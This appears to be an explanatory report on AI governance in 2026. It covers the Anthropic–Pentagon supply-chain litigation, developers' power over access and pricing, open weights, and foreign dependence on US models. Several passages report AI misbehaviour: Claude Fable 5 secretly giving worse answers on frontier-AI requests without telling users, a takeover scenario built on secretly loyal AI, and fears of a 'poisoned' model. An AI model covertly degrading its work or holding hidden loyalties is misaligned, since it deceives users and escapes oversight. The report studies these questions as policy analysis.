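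### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic, and The Decoder's *Anthropic calls Pentagon's supply chain risk label illegal* says OpenAI took over the deal. OpenAI said the department could use its models for all lawful purposes, but that the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using the models to direct autonomous weapons. The weapons clause applied where law or the department's own policy required human control. OpenAI said it would enforce these limits by supplying the models only through the cloud, keeping control of its safeguards and involving its own security-cleared staff.

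In an internal memo written the same day and later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He had just lost the business to a rival, so his opinion deserves somewhat less weight. But OpenAI's limit was tied to the department's policy on human control and would loosen if the department relaxed that policy, while Anthropic's would not change. OpenAI did keep more technical control over its models than Anthropic had over Claude, because it still ran its own safeguards.

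### From the announcement to the courts

Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February, and the government acted the next day.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announces the supply-chain designation and bars military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs formal determinations under two statutes. Anthropic receives notice the next day. |
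| 9 March | Anthropic sues in the Northern District of California and in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. |
| 26 March | The California court issues a preliminary injunction against the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the first statute. |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the designation under the second statute while it considers the case. |
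| 27 August | The California court grants Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims. |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit rules 2–1 for the department. |

In April the D.C. Circuit weighed financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing how the Department of War obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The United States was then fighting Iran. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the department reviewed its decision and reaffirmed it on 3 June.

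### The two statutes

Supply-chain laws let a government exclude a supplier whose product might contain a hidden danger, such as a router with a backdoor. Congress passed one such law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, after concerns in 2010 about attacks through imported technology. Another, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the appeals court distinguished the two.

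| Element | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise *subvert* | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise *manipulate* |
| What it would be done to | A national security system | Covered information-technology products |
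| Whether motive matters | Yes; the California court read the law as aimed at covert, hostile acts | No, according to the D.C. Circuit majority |
| What the secretary found | Exclusion is necessary and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, plus an urgent national security interest |
| Result for Anthropic | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The outcome depended largely on the meaning of "adversary" and "manipulate". Anthropic had stated its limits openly and had no evident wish to damage anything, so it was hard to call the company an adversary planning sabotage. But training a model to refuse certain tasks changes how it works, and a broad reading of "manipulate" can include that.

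### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic's conduct didn't meet the first statute's definition. She reasoned that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking awkward questions or insisting on contract terms.

The department's evidence was also weak. Its only analysis was a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the decision. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no access that would let it do so, which the government didn't contest. The government argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned", but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. The statute also required Hegseth to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, and he had not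 done so.

On free speech, the court asked whether Anthropic had engaged in protected speech, whether the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and whether the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. Michael's memo weakened the government's case on motive, since he had written that Anthropic's risk level rose partly because it was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms in private. Lin was not persuaded, because the department had accepted the two limits for about two years, and on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

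Lin also found that the government had violated due process by acting without first giving Anthropic a chance to respond. Hegseth's lawyers conceded that he had no legal authority to bar contractors from all business with the company. However, Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and Lin accepted that the department was free to choose another AI supplier.

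### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reached a different result under the second statute. They held that Anthropic manipulates the design and operation of Claude when it trains restrictions into the model. They had "no reason to doubt" that the company acts with "noble intentions", but said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

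According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority relied on evidence that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing some tasks government users requested, and that the parties had disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude would fail to engage when needed.

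This seems to conflict with the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which found that the limits on military use were purely contractual and that Anthropic couldn't enforce them technologically. The two findings are compatible if they refer to different moments. Anthropic can't access a model that is already installed, but it could train the next one to refuse. The department's tests would probably catch a new refusal if the model refused consistently, because the testers use prompts that imitate real tasks. A refusal that appeared only in rare circumstances would be harder to find. At the May hearing, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The concern is fair, but it applies to every developer's models.

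Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that Congress passed the 2018 law to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not have in mind a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

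The majority has the stronger argument about "any person", which is plainly broader than "an adversary". "Otherwise manipulate" is less clear because it ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often read a general word in light of the specific ones before it. If it covers any deliberate change to how a product works, it covers almost everything a developer does. Every leading model on general sale is trained to refuse some requests, so on this reading every leading developer manipulates its product, and the definition no longer helps to separate dangerous suppliers from safe ones. The remaining protection comes from the secretary's findings, which judges review with considerable deference on national security.

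### Free speech and contract terms

The two courts also disagreed about retaliation. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI policy. The majority also rejected the due process claim because the department had promptly explained the exclusion and let the company contest it.

The courts disagree partly because they were judging different measures. Lin considered a government-wide ban, an order cutting Anthropic off from contractors' private business, and a supply-chain designation. The D.C. Circuit considered only an exclusion from the department's own systems and from contractors' work for the department. An ordinary buyer might drop a supplier that refused a term it considered essential, even if the supplier never spoke to the press. But a contract dispute doesn't explain why the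 housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude. Lin's finding of retaliation is therefore most convincing for the broadest measures. It is less certain for the narrow exclusion, though Michael's words make it hard to believe that Anthropic's public criticism played no part.

### Further review

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Anthropic also argued that the department had bypassed the statute's notice requirements and that the judges had overlooked evidence of retaliation. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek,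 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In early December no decision on the request had been reported, so the September ruling stood.

The California case may not be over either. The government was expected to appeal the August judgment, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). It had already appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, where both sides agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision.

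### What the rulings leave each side able to do

For now, the department can remove Claude from its systems, forbid contractors to use Anthropic's products in their work for it, and insist that its contracts allow all lawful uses. While the California judgment stands, the department can't use section 3252 against Anthropic on these grounds or punish contractors for unrelated business with the company, and other agencies can't enforce the president's ban. Neither court decided whether the government could use the Defense Production Act to compel a developer to supply a model without its limits, because Hegseth never carried out his threat to do so.

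The military has prevailed on use within its own systems, but the developer has kept the right not to sell. Anthropic can still refuse the department's terms, criticise it publicly, and sell to private customers and other federal agencies. A military contractor can use Claude in its civilian business. But Anthropic can't keep the department as a customer and maintain its two limits unless the department agrees to them.

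Under the September ruling, the department can exclude a supplier for training a restriction into a model, even if the supplier disclosed it and acted in good faith. Exclusion also affects the supplier's sales through other contractors. Earlier acceptance offers little protection, since the department had cleared Anthropic for secret work while both limits were in force.

Leaving the limits out of the model wouldn't remove the risk either. The majority was concerned that Anthropic could enforce its contract through future training, as could any developer that trains its own models. A limit written only into the contract is also easier for the military to break unnoticed. A supplier could reduce the risk by getting the department to agree to each restriction in writing and letting it test the model for refusals, but the next secretary could still object to what the previous one had accepted.

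## How does deciding who gets access give companies power, and would open release reduce it?

Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer but kept the right to refuse a sale. That right gives a developer far more power over most other customers, because few can retaliate the way a defence department can. A developer can also choose who gets a capability first, set its price, cut a customer off, keep rivals from using the model, or keep it for its own use for a while. In 2026, OpenAI threatened to cut a customer off, and Anthropic and OpenAI between them did all the others, though some of these actions gave them less power than it seemed.

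### Choosing who goes first

When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, it was also choosing among competitors. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were launch partners, while many of their rivals were not on the public list. Axios reported that organisations spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Security firms had long competed mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also competed on access to models.

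It is unclear how large an advantage access gives. In June 2026, Axios still treated as an open question whether vetted users would build products that others couldn't match. The lobbying shows only that companies expected to gain something. But that expectation alone can give a developer influence, because an organisation waiting for a decision on access has a reason not to criticise the developer.

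### Setting the price

A developer can also ration a publicly sold model by charging a high price. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview, according to The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026).

The host also decides how long an older, cheaper model stays available. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3 and several related models would stop working in its API on 11 December. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) lists the prices of the replacements. The last column below applies those prices to a hypothetical company that sends GPT-5 mini a billion tokens a month and gets 200 million back.

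| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI is retiring | $0.25 | $2.00 | $650 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, the replacement OpenAI recommends | $1.00 | $5.00 | $2,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper alternative | $0.10 | $0.50 | $200 |

If the company follows OpenAI's recommendation, its bill triples, although it gets a better model. It can cut its bill by more than two thirds by switching to Luna instead, if Luna is good enough. So OpenAI can force a customer to switch models, but can't easily make it pay more while a cheap alternative exists. A customer that has fine-tuned GPT-5 mini (trained it further for its own work) is worse off because the fine-tuned version stops working on the same day.

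### Withdrawing supply

Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several developers. On 14 August 2026, Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also owns OpenAI's competitor xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day.

In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI also said it would not give Cursor future models and named Astra as a model whose use it had to control more closely.

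OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since it sells a competing tool, Codex. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, argued that the decision turned access to models into a way to compete and strengthened Codex. Distrust of Musk and the wish to sell more Codex would each have led to the same decision, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

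Losing access to OpenAI's models would have done Cursor little immediate damage. In International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the models served about 5% of the tool's traffic. Programmers could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts or reached the models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Truell complained more about trust, because Cursor had relied on OpenAI's platform as "neutral infrastructure".

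OpenAI did not cut Cursor off. It extended access beyond November and on 2 December announced a new agreement to supply the tool, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the deal includes Astra and stronger protections on how the company may use OpenAI's models and their answers. OpenAI seems to have got better terms by threatening to withdraw access, although neither side disclosed the price. Cursor had a rich owner and used other models for 95% of its traffic. A start-up that depended on OpenAI for most of its product would have had much less bargaining power.

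### Limiting what rivals can do

Anthropic used Fable 5 to hold back possible competitors. The original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, describes safeguards against "frontier LLM development", which includes building the systems that train large language models and designing AI chips. Unlike the separate safeguards against distillation, these were hidden from users. When they detected such a request, Fable would give a worse answer without telling the user. Anthropic's methods included changing the prompt, training the model slightly differently, and adding steering vectors, which are numbers that push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction.

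Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That sounds negligible, but if the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, Fable would have weakened at least 30% of its answers to them:

0.03% ÷ 0.1% = 30%

AI developers probably send more than the average customer, so the true share may have been lower.

Researchers protested within hours of the launch. The next day, Anthropic told Fortune that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). It kept the restriction but made it visible, like Fable's other safeguards.

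Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable would speed up other developers that lacked comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how serious this risk was. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, replied that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own research, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. His objection is a good one, because limiting everyone except Anthropic makes the world safer only if Anthropic is more careful than the developers it slows down, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that.

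*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the motive may have been partly commercial but still calls the restriction legitimate, and treats the secrecy as the serious mistake. Secrecy matters for power as well as for honesty, because a researcher who is openly refused can try another company's model, while one who gets a secretly weakened answer may conclude that the idea was bad and drop it.

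### Using the model before anyone else

A developer always has its own model before its customers do. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives two examples. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 and had still not released it in April 2025. Employees may also have versions without the public model's refusals.

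The main advantage is that a developer can use its strongest model to help build the next one. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively before its launch in June 2026. The company judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, and it saw no sustained doubling of its rate of progress that it could attribute to AI. METR, an outside group that tested the model, reached a consistent conclusion. On that evidence, a few months of private use sped up Anthropic's work but did not give it a runaway lead.

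A private head start would be worth much more if AI could do all the research itself. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, within four months of that point. Davidson and colleagues compare that much progress to the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The estimate is one researcher's forecast of something that has never happened, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it shows why the length of a head start is a poor measure of its value.

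### The argument about coups

Davidson and colleagues argue that exclusive access to advanced AI could eventually let a small group take over a country:

1. AI becomes better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking.
2. Very few projects have such AI, because it costs too much, because one project automates its research and pulls ahead, or because a government merges the projects.
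3. Inside a project, most people lose access to the dangerous abilities. A chief executive or head of state demands an exemption, and AI replaces the researchers who would otherwise need access.
4. The few people with access use it to seize power. They might develop weapons in secret, take over the military's autonomous systems by hacking, or weaken a democracy gradually through propaganda and legal loopholes.

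Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. In the paper's scenario, AI does their work. The paper also discusses AI systems loyal to one leader, openly or in secret. Exclusive access would make secret loyalty easier to arrange, since an auditor with weaker AI might not detect it.

The argument depends on several assumptions.

| Assumption | Support in the paper | Objection |
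|---|---|---|
| AI will far surpass the models of 2025 | Many researchers and executives think AI could surpass human experts within 5 or 10 years | Experts' forecasts differ by decades |
| One project, or a few, will hold a long lead | The cost of developing a frontier model rises about 2.5 times a year, and automated research could speed up the leader | The computing needed for a given level of performance falls to a third each year, so others can catch up |
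| Leaders can get unrestricted access and conceal it | They control their organisations, and no rule in April 2025 made developers publish what their internal models could do | Staff, cloud suppliers or officials may notice |
| Better AI is enough to overcome the state | Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions | Weapons need factories and materials, and nobody can hijack an autonomous army before a state has built one |
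| Someone in a position to seize power will try | Modest ambitions can grow, though the paper makes no claim about how common this is | Many leaders may never want to |

The argument depends most on the assumption about a long lead. Davidson and colleagues accept that if everyone had these abilities, different groups could keep each other in check. They also list evidence against their forecast of fewer projects. In a dataset of the most expensive models to train, they count four groups between 2000 and 2020 and more than twenty since then. They still think the forces that concentrate development are stronger overall.

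*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that competitors and open models will quickly gain skills like those of Mythos, and warns that fewer people will then be needed to disrupt a country's digital infrastructure at a critical moment. This spread would weaken the argument that exclusive access gives companies power, but it would also help small groups that never had privileged access.

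Efforts to prevent a coup could be dangerous too. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the paper, raised the cynical possibility that a leader who feared a coup might put allies in charge of AI companies or race faster against China. Another commenter answered that only one small group can win such a contest, so almost everyone has reason to prefer shared limits. Davidson and colleagues make the same case for cooperation.

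The argument overstates companies' power in 2026, since one letter from the Commerce Department was enough to take Fable 5 offline. But developers have begun to reserve their most dangerous capabilities for a small number of people, which is part of the third step. They have sensible safety reasons for doing so, though someone who wanted exclusive access for worse reasons could give the same explanation.

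### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI's capability index combines models' results on many tests into one score. Epoch AI counted 17 lead changes between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader stayed first for about seven weeks. A company that expects to lose first place within two months has little time to exploit that lead.

A customer's protection depends on how good the next-best model is. Suppose the leading model is worth $50,000 a month to a company and its closest rival is worth $45,000. If the leading model's developer refuses to serve the company, the company loses $5,000 a month plus the cost of switching. That loss also roughly limits how much more than the rival the developer can charge before the company switches. Cursor could stay calm about OpenAI's notice because Cursor already offered its users several close substitutes.

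Now suppose that the company wants help writing exploits, that every leading developer withholds it, and that the best model that will still help is worth only $15,000 a month. A refusal now costs the company $35,000 a month, seven times as much. Which developer leads the index doesn't matter, because the company can't buy the capability from any of them. This can happen without collusion, since the developers may all fear the same misuse or face the same government pressure.

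OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict some of the same uses. Both reserve exploit development mainly for organisations they have vetted. Anthropic's terms ban using Claude to build competing models, and OpenAI said in a notice to Cursor that OpenAI's terms are similar to xAI's. A customer who dislikes one company's rules may find much the same rules at another.

The lead can change often even when only a few companies ever hold it. According to Davidson and colleagues, by April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the results on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. The index can't rank a model without published scores, so it may miss a company whose unreleased model is ahead.

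### The case for open weights

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the best-known case for open release in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). He argued that a company that holds the weights doesn't depend on a supplier that might change its prices or rules, and that open release would stop power from concentrating in a few companies. He acknowledged that Meta had its own interest in open release, because it didn't make its money from selling access to models and didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed system.

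Open weights would reduce some of the powers described above much more than others. A developer can't retire, reprice or secretly weaken a copy that runs on someone else's computer. This also helps outside researchers, who need to know that the model they are testing is the one they think it is. Under Fable 5's original policy, a researcher who used Anthropic's hosted service could not have been sure of that.

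Cursor's experience shows the commercial benefit of open release. It had built its coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and OpenAI could not stop it. But political pressure can make it hard to keep using even an open model. UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* reports, citing CNBC, that Cursor told two US House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. The committees concluded that the United States had no open model competitive enough on price and performance. They recommended a national effort to build such models, with government computing power and lawful access to advanced US models for training.

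Open release does little to change who gets a model first. The developer can still use the model privately for months, share it with favoured partners and publish the weights only when that suits it. It can also stop publishing the weights of new models. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. People who had downloaded earlier Llama models could keep them but had no right to later ones.

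### The reply from Seger and colleagues

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, agreed that open release had benefited most software and most AI. But they argued that the risks of some future models might outweigh those benefits, and that developers should not open-source such models, at least at first. They saw outside scrutiny, faster progress and wider control over AI as real benefits of open release, but said developers and governments could pursue them in other ways, such as giving auditors and researchers special access to a hosted model or giving the public a say through regulation.

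They also stressed that release is irreversible, whereas a developer that keeps a model closed can still publish it later. This is a good reason to wait when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is. That reason gets weaker as similar open models appear elsewhere, because waiting then prevents less harm.

Most alternatives to open weights depend on the company whose power they are supposed to limit. A developer that grants a researcher special access can also end it, so the researcher may hesitate to publish criticism. Such access would be a real substitute only if the developer couldn't withdraw it at will.

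Davidson and colleagues, who worry about concentrated power more than most, want several independent groups to have access to AI capabilities, which could fall well short of giving everyone access. They accept that publishing all capabilities would do the most to prevent exclusive access, but think some are too dangerous to publish. They would share planning and strategy skills widely, and give cyber skills first to people who secure critical systems, with several independent parties monitoring the use. Military capabilities would stay restricted, and more than one government body would oversee them.

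Open release is hardest to decide on for capabilities that every leading developer restricts. Releasing the weights would reduce company power most in these cases, because customers have no other supplier, but it would also give attackers those capabilities. The choice is much easier for ordinary coding or translation, where open models can keep prices down without adding much danger.

### Sharing use, profits and decisions

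People who call for "democratising" AI can mean different things. In another 2023 paper, *Democratising AI*, Seger and other colleagues distinguished between wider use of AI, wider sharing of its profits, and wider sharing of decisions about it.

Releasing a model's weights does most to widen who can use the model. Anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and companies without the hardware can pay a host to run it for them. Competition among hosts tends to push prices down.

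Open weights do much less to share profits. Cursor built a product on a free Chinese model, and SpaceX paid $60 billion for the whole company, but the model's open weights gave the public no claim on that money. Cloud companies can also earn a great deal by running open models for others. Sharing profits more widely would require taxes, public ownership or a binding promise by a developer to give away part of any very large profits.

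Control over a developer's decisions is the hardest kind of power to share by releasing model weights. People who download a model get no say in what the developer trains next, which risks it tests for, or whether it publishes the next version. Critics got Anthropic to change its policy on Fable 5 in about a day, though they had neither the weights nor a vote. They could do this because the system card had disclosed the hidden limits and because Anthropic chose to listen.

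## What happens to countries that do not control the models?

Users who objected to Fable 5's hidden limits got Anthropic to change them within about a day. People abroad had much less influence a few days later, when the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They cannot vote in US elections, and a contract with Anthropic gave them no claim on the department.

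*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes this kind of power. Farrell and Newman argue that global networks grow around a few hubs, partly because newcomers connect where most others already are. Many scholars had instead expected global trade to make countries depend on one another fairly evenly. In Farrell and Newman's terms, a state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") and observe what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). The second term comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else.

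A state that controls a hub also needs laws and agencies that can make the hub's owner act. By 2019 the United States and its allies could watch other countries through SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange transfers, and could cut them off from it. On the internet, the United States could watch other countries but not cut them off, because it had no institution that could order its internet companies to do so.

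### Is a hosted model a chokepoint?

In May 2024, the Biden administration was considering export controls on closed models. Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, said it remained to be seen whether anyone could turn them into a workable chokepoint, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *U.S. eyes curbs on China's access to AI software behind apps* (2024). Two years later, one export-control letter took two models offline worldwide. The United States thus had a kind of control over hosted AI that it lacked over the internet. It also didn't need an ally's consent, as it would with SWIFT, which is a Belgian company.

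A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, but an engineer can switch from Claude to a rival model without persuading anyone else to move. Farrell and Newman note that the oil market has no single point of control because it has many suppliers. The same would be true of AI if there were plenty of good models from different countries.

For now, most of the leading closed models come from companies under the US government's jurisdiction. If Anthropic alone refuses to serve a French engineering firm, the firm can switch to a close American rival and lose little. If the US government bars foreigners from all the leading American models, the firm loses those substitutes too. The June ban was closer to the first case, because it covered only one developer's two newest models.

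### Can governments see users' queries?

Farrell and Newman recount how the US government could compel technology companies under the PRISM programme to hand over records about people outside the United States. The Cloud Act, a 2018 law, lets US officials seek data from companies with US headquarters even when the data is stored abroad. The law would presumably cover stored conversations with a chatbot, and Anthropic keeps traffic from its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days.

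US intelligence agencies may be collecting foreign users' queries from AI companies, though this is not publicly documented. The queries would be valuable. For example, a finance ministry that asks a hosted model to check its tax software sends in the code and gets back a list of weaknesses, which is close to what a foreign spy would want.

On 23 November 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told US diplomats to defend the Cloud Act, according to EUalive's *Rubio tells diplomats to defend U.S. data access law* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report. In his cable, Rubio pointed to the Justice Department's oversight of requests and companies' right to go to court, and said that Chinese law gives companies no effective appeal. The dispute shows that storing data in Frankfurt with an American company doesn't necessarily keep it out of reach of US authorities, but it concerns cloud data in general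 and isn't evidence that anyone is reading AI queries.

Running a downloaded model on local computers gives much better protection, whether its developer is American or Chinese.

### Who lost access in June

Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, nearly midnight in Paris. The company protested that the government was recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models* reports that users in Europe lost both models but kept older ones such as Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. The order also barred foreign employees, including Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had recently joined Anthropic, according to *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026).

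The immediate damage was probably modest, since Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few organisations could have come to depend on it. Foreign governments had more reason to worry about the precedent. The European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", and called the episode another reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty. Amodei attended a working meal with G7 leaders the following week.

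The ban showed that the United States could cut other countries off. As far as is publicly known, Washington demanded nothing from them in return for lifting it, so the ban was not an attempt to coerce them.

Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so the ban hurt American customers too, which gave foreigners a little protection. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. If developers add them, a future order could cut off foreigners alone, with much less political backlash in the United States.

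### Who got early access abroad

All 11 of Project Glasswing's named launch partners were based in the United States, and JPMorganChase was the only bank among them. Anthropic worked with the US government, among others, before it extended the scheme abroad in June. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use Mythos Preview. Many of the new members were suppliers whose code other countries rely on, so some of the benefit would reach countries without a member.

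Anthropic didn't name the countries in its announcement or identify which applicants it refused or delayed. A central bank outside the scheme therefore can't tell from the announcement whether comparable banks abroad already have the model. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 Sol later that month, and O'Brien reported that it also had not named any of the roughly 20 customers approved for the preview.

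Britain has a different kind of access. The UK's AI Security Institute gets models to test, in some cases with the safeguards off, and it helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The British government therefore learns early what a model can do. Developers get a skilled outside tester in return, which gives Britain something to bargain with.

But the June letter made no exception for allies, so British companies lost access to Fable along with everyone else. Even the Institute's early access could end if the unpublished US review framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner lists this as an open question.

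### What other countries can do

A country that wants to depend less on American decisions has four main options, and it can combine them.

| Response | What it gains | Main cost | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain for access | The strongest models, while the deal lasts | Concessions on trade, investment or data centres | US law and the administration of the day |
| Build a national or joint model | A model that no foreign government can switch off | Huge spending on computing and power, with no guarantee of catching up | Imported chips |
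| Buy from a European supplier such as Mistral | A supplier under European law, available now | Weaker models than the American leaders' | The supplier's survival and ownership; imported chips |
| Run Chinese open-weight models | Capable, cheap models on local machines | Hardware, security testing and possible friction with Washington | Chinese developers, for every later version |

European researchers disagreed about whether to build their own models or secure access to foreign ones. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", a joint European investment in models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe couldn't develop models that compete with Mythos. He proposed securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centres, backed by credible trade threats.

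A country that relies on American models would get more protection from being able to threaten retaliation than from a contract. A developer can promise a customer ten years of service, but it still has to obey an export order from its own government. An agreement between governments would be stronger, though the next administration might abandon it. The dependent country therefore needs to supply something that the United States would miss if it were withheld.

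In *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, Dada proposes a coalition of countries that each control part of the supply chain. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, South Korea makes high-bandwidth memory, and Japan makes much of the other chip-making equipment. One country's leverage might disappear with the next change in technology, but several countries together would be harder to ignore. Europe has 5% of the world's AI computing, while the United States has more than 75%. Dada wants Europe to reach 20% within five years, partly by hosting American companies in return for guaranteed access.

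Her plan would put more of the hub on European soil, where European governments have some authority over it. That would strengthen Europe's bargaining position in a dispute, but the American owners would still be subject to US export controls, so service would not be guaranteed. A coalition that threatened to withhold chip-making machines would also be using a chokepoint, and would run the same risk of driving its customers to build alternatives.

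Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen told The Decoder that Europe lacks the large data centres and electricity needed to build models, and that German power generation has fallen back to its 1985 level. He also said that the French company Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, had "fallen far behind" over the past two years. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen wanted several European providers because companies might stop releasing open weights.

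Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy defined digital sovereignty as being able to use critical technology during a geopolitical conflict, which is more achievable than self-sufficiency. By that standard, a Mistral model that is a year or two behind could still be worth having, because it could keep a tax office's correspondence moving during a cut-off even if it couldn't find flaws as well as Mythos does. The gap matters much more for cyber defence, where an attacker may have the better model.

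On 7 July, the European Commission published an action plan that mixes these approaches. In it, the Commission concedes that companies mostly develop frontier capabilities outside the EU and that opaque processes often determine who can use them. Mondaq's *EU Commission Publishes Cybersecurity And AI Action Plan* (2026) lists the plan's main actions, including a blueprint for European access to advanced cyber models and a secure testing platform, both due by the end of 2026. The blueprint is to set criteria for which authorities, researchers and infrastructure operators should get access, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ παρουσιάζει σχέδιο δράσης για AI και κυβερνοασφάλεια* (2026). But American developers and officials would still decide whether to grant that access.

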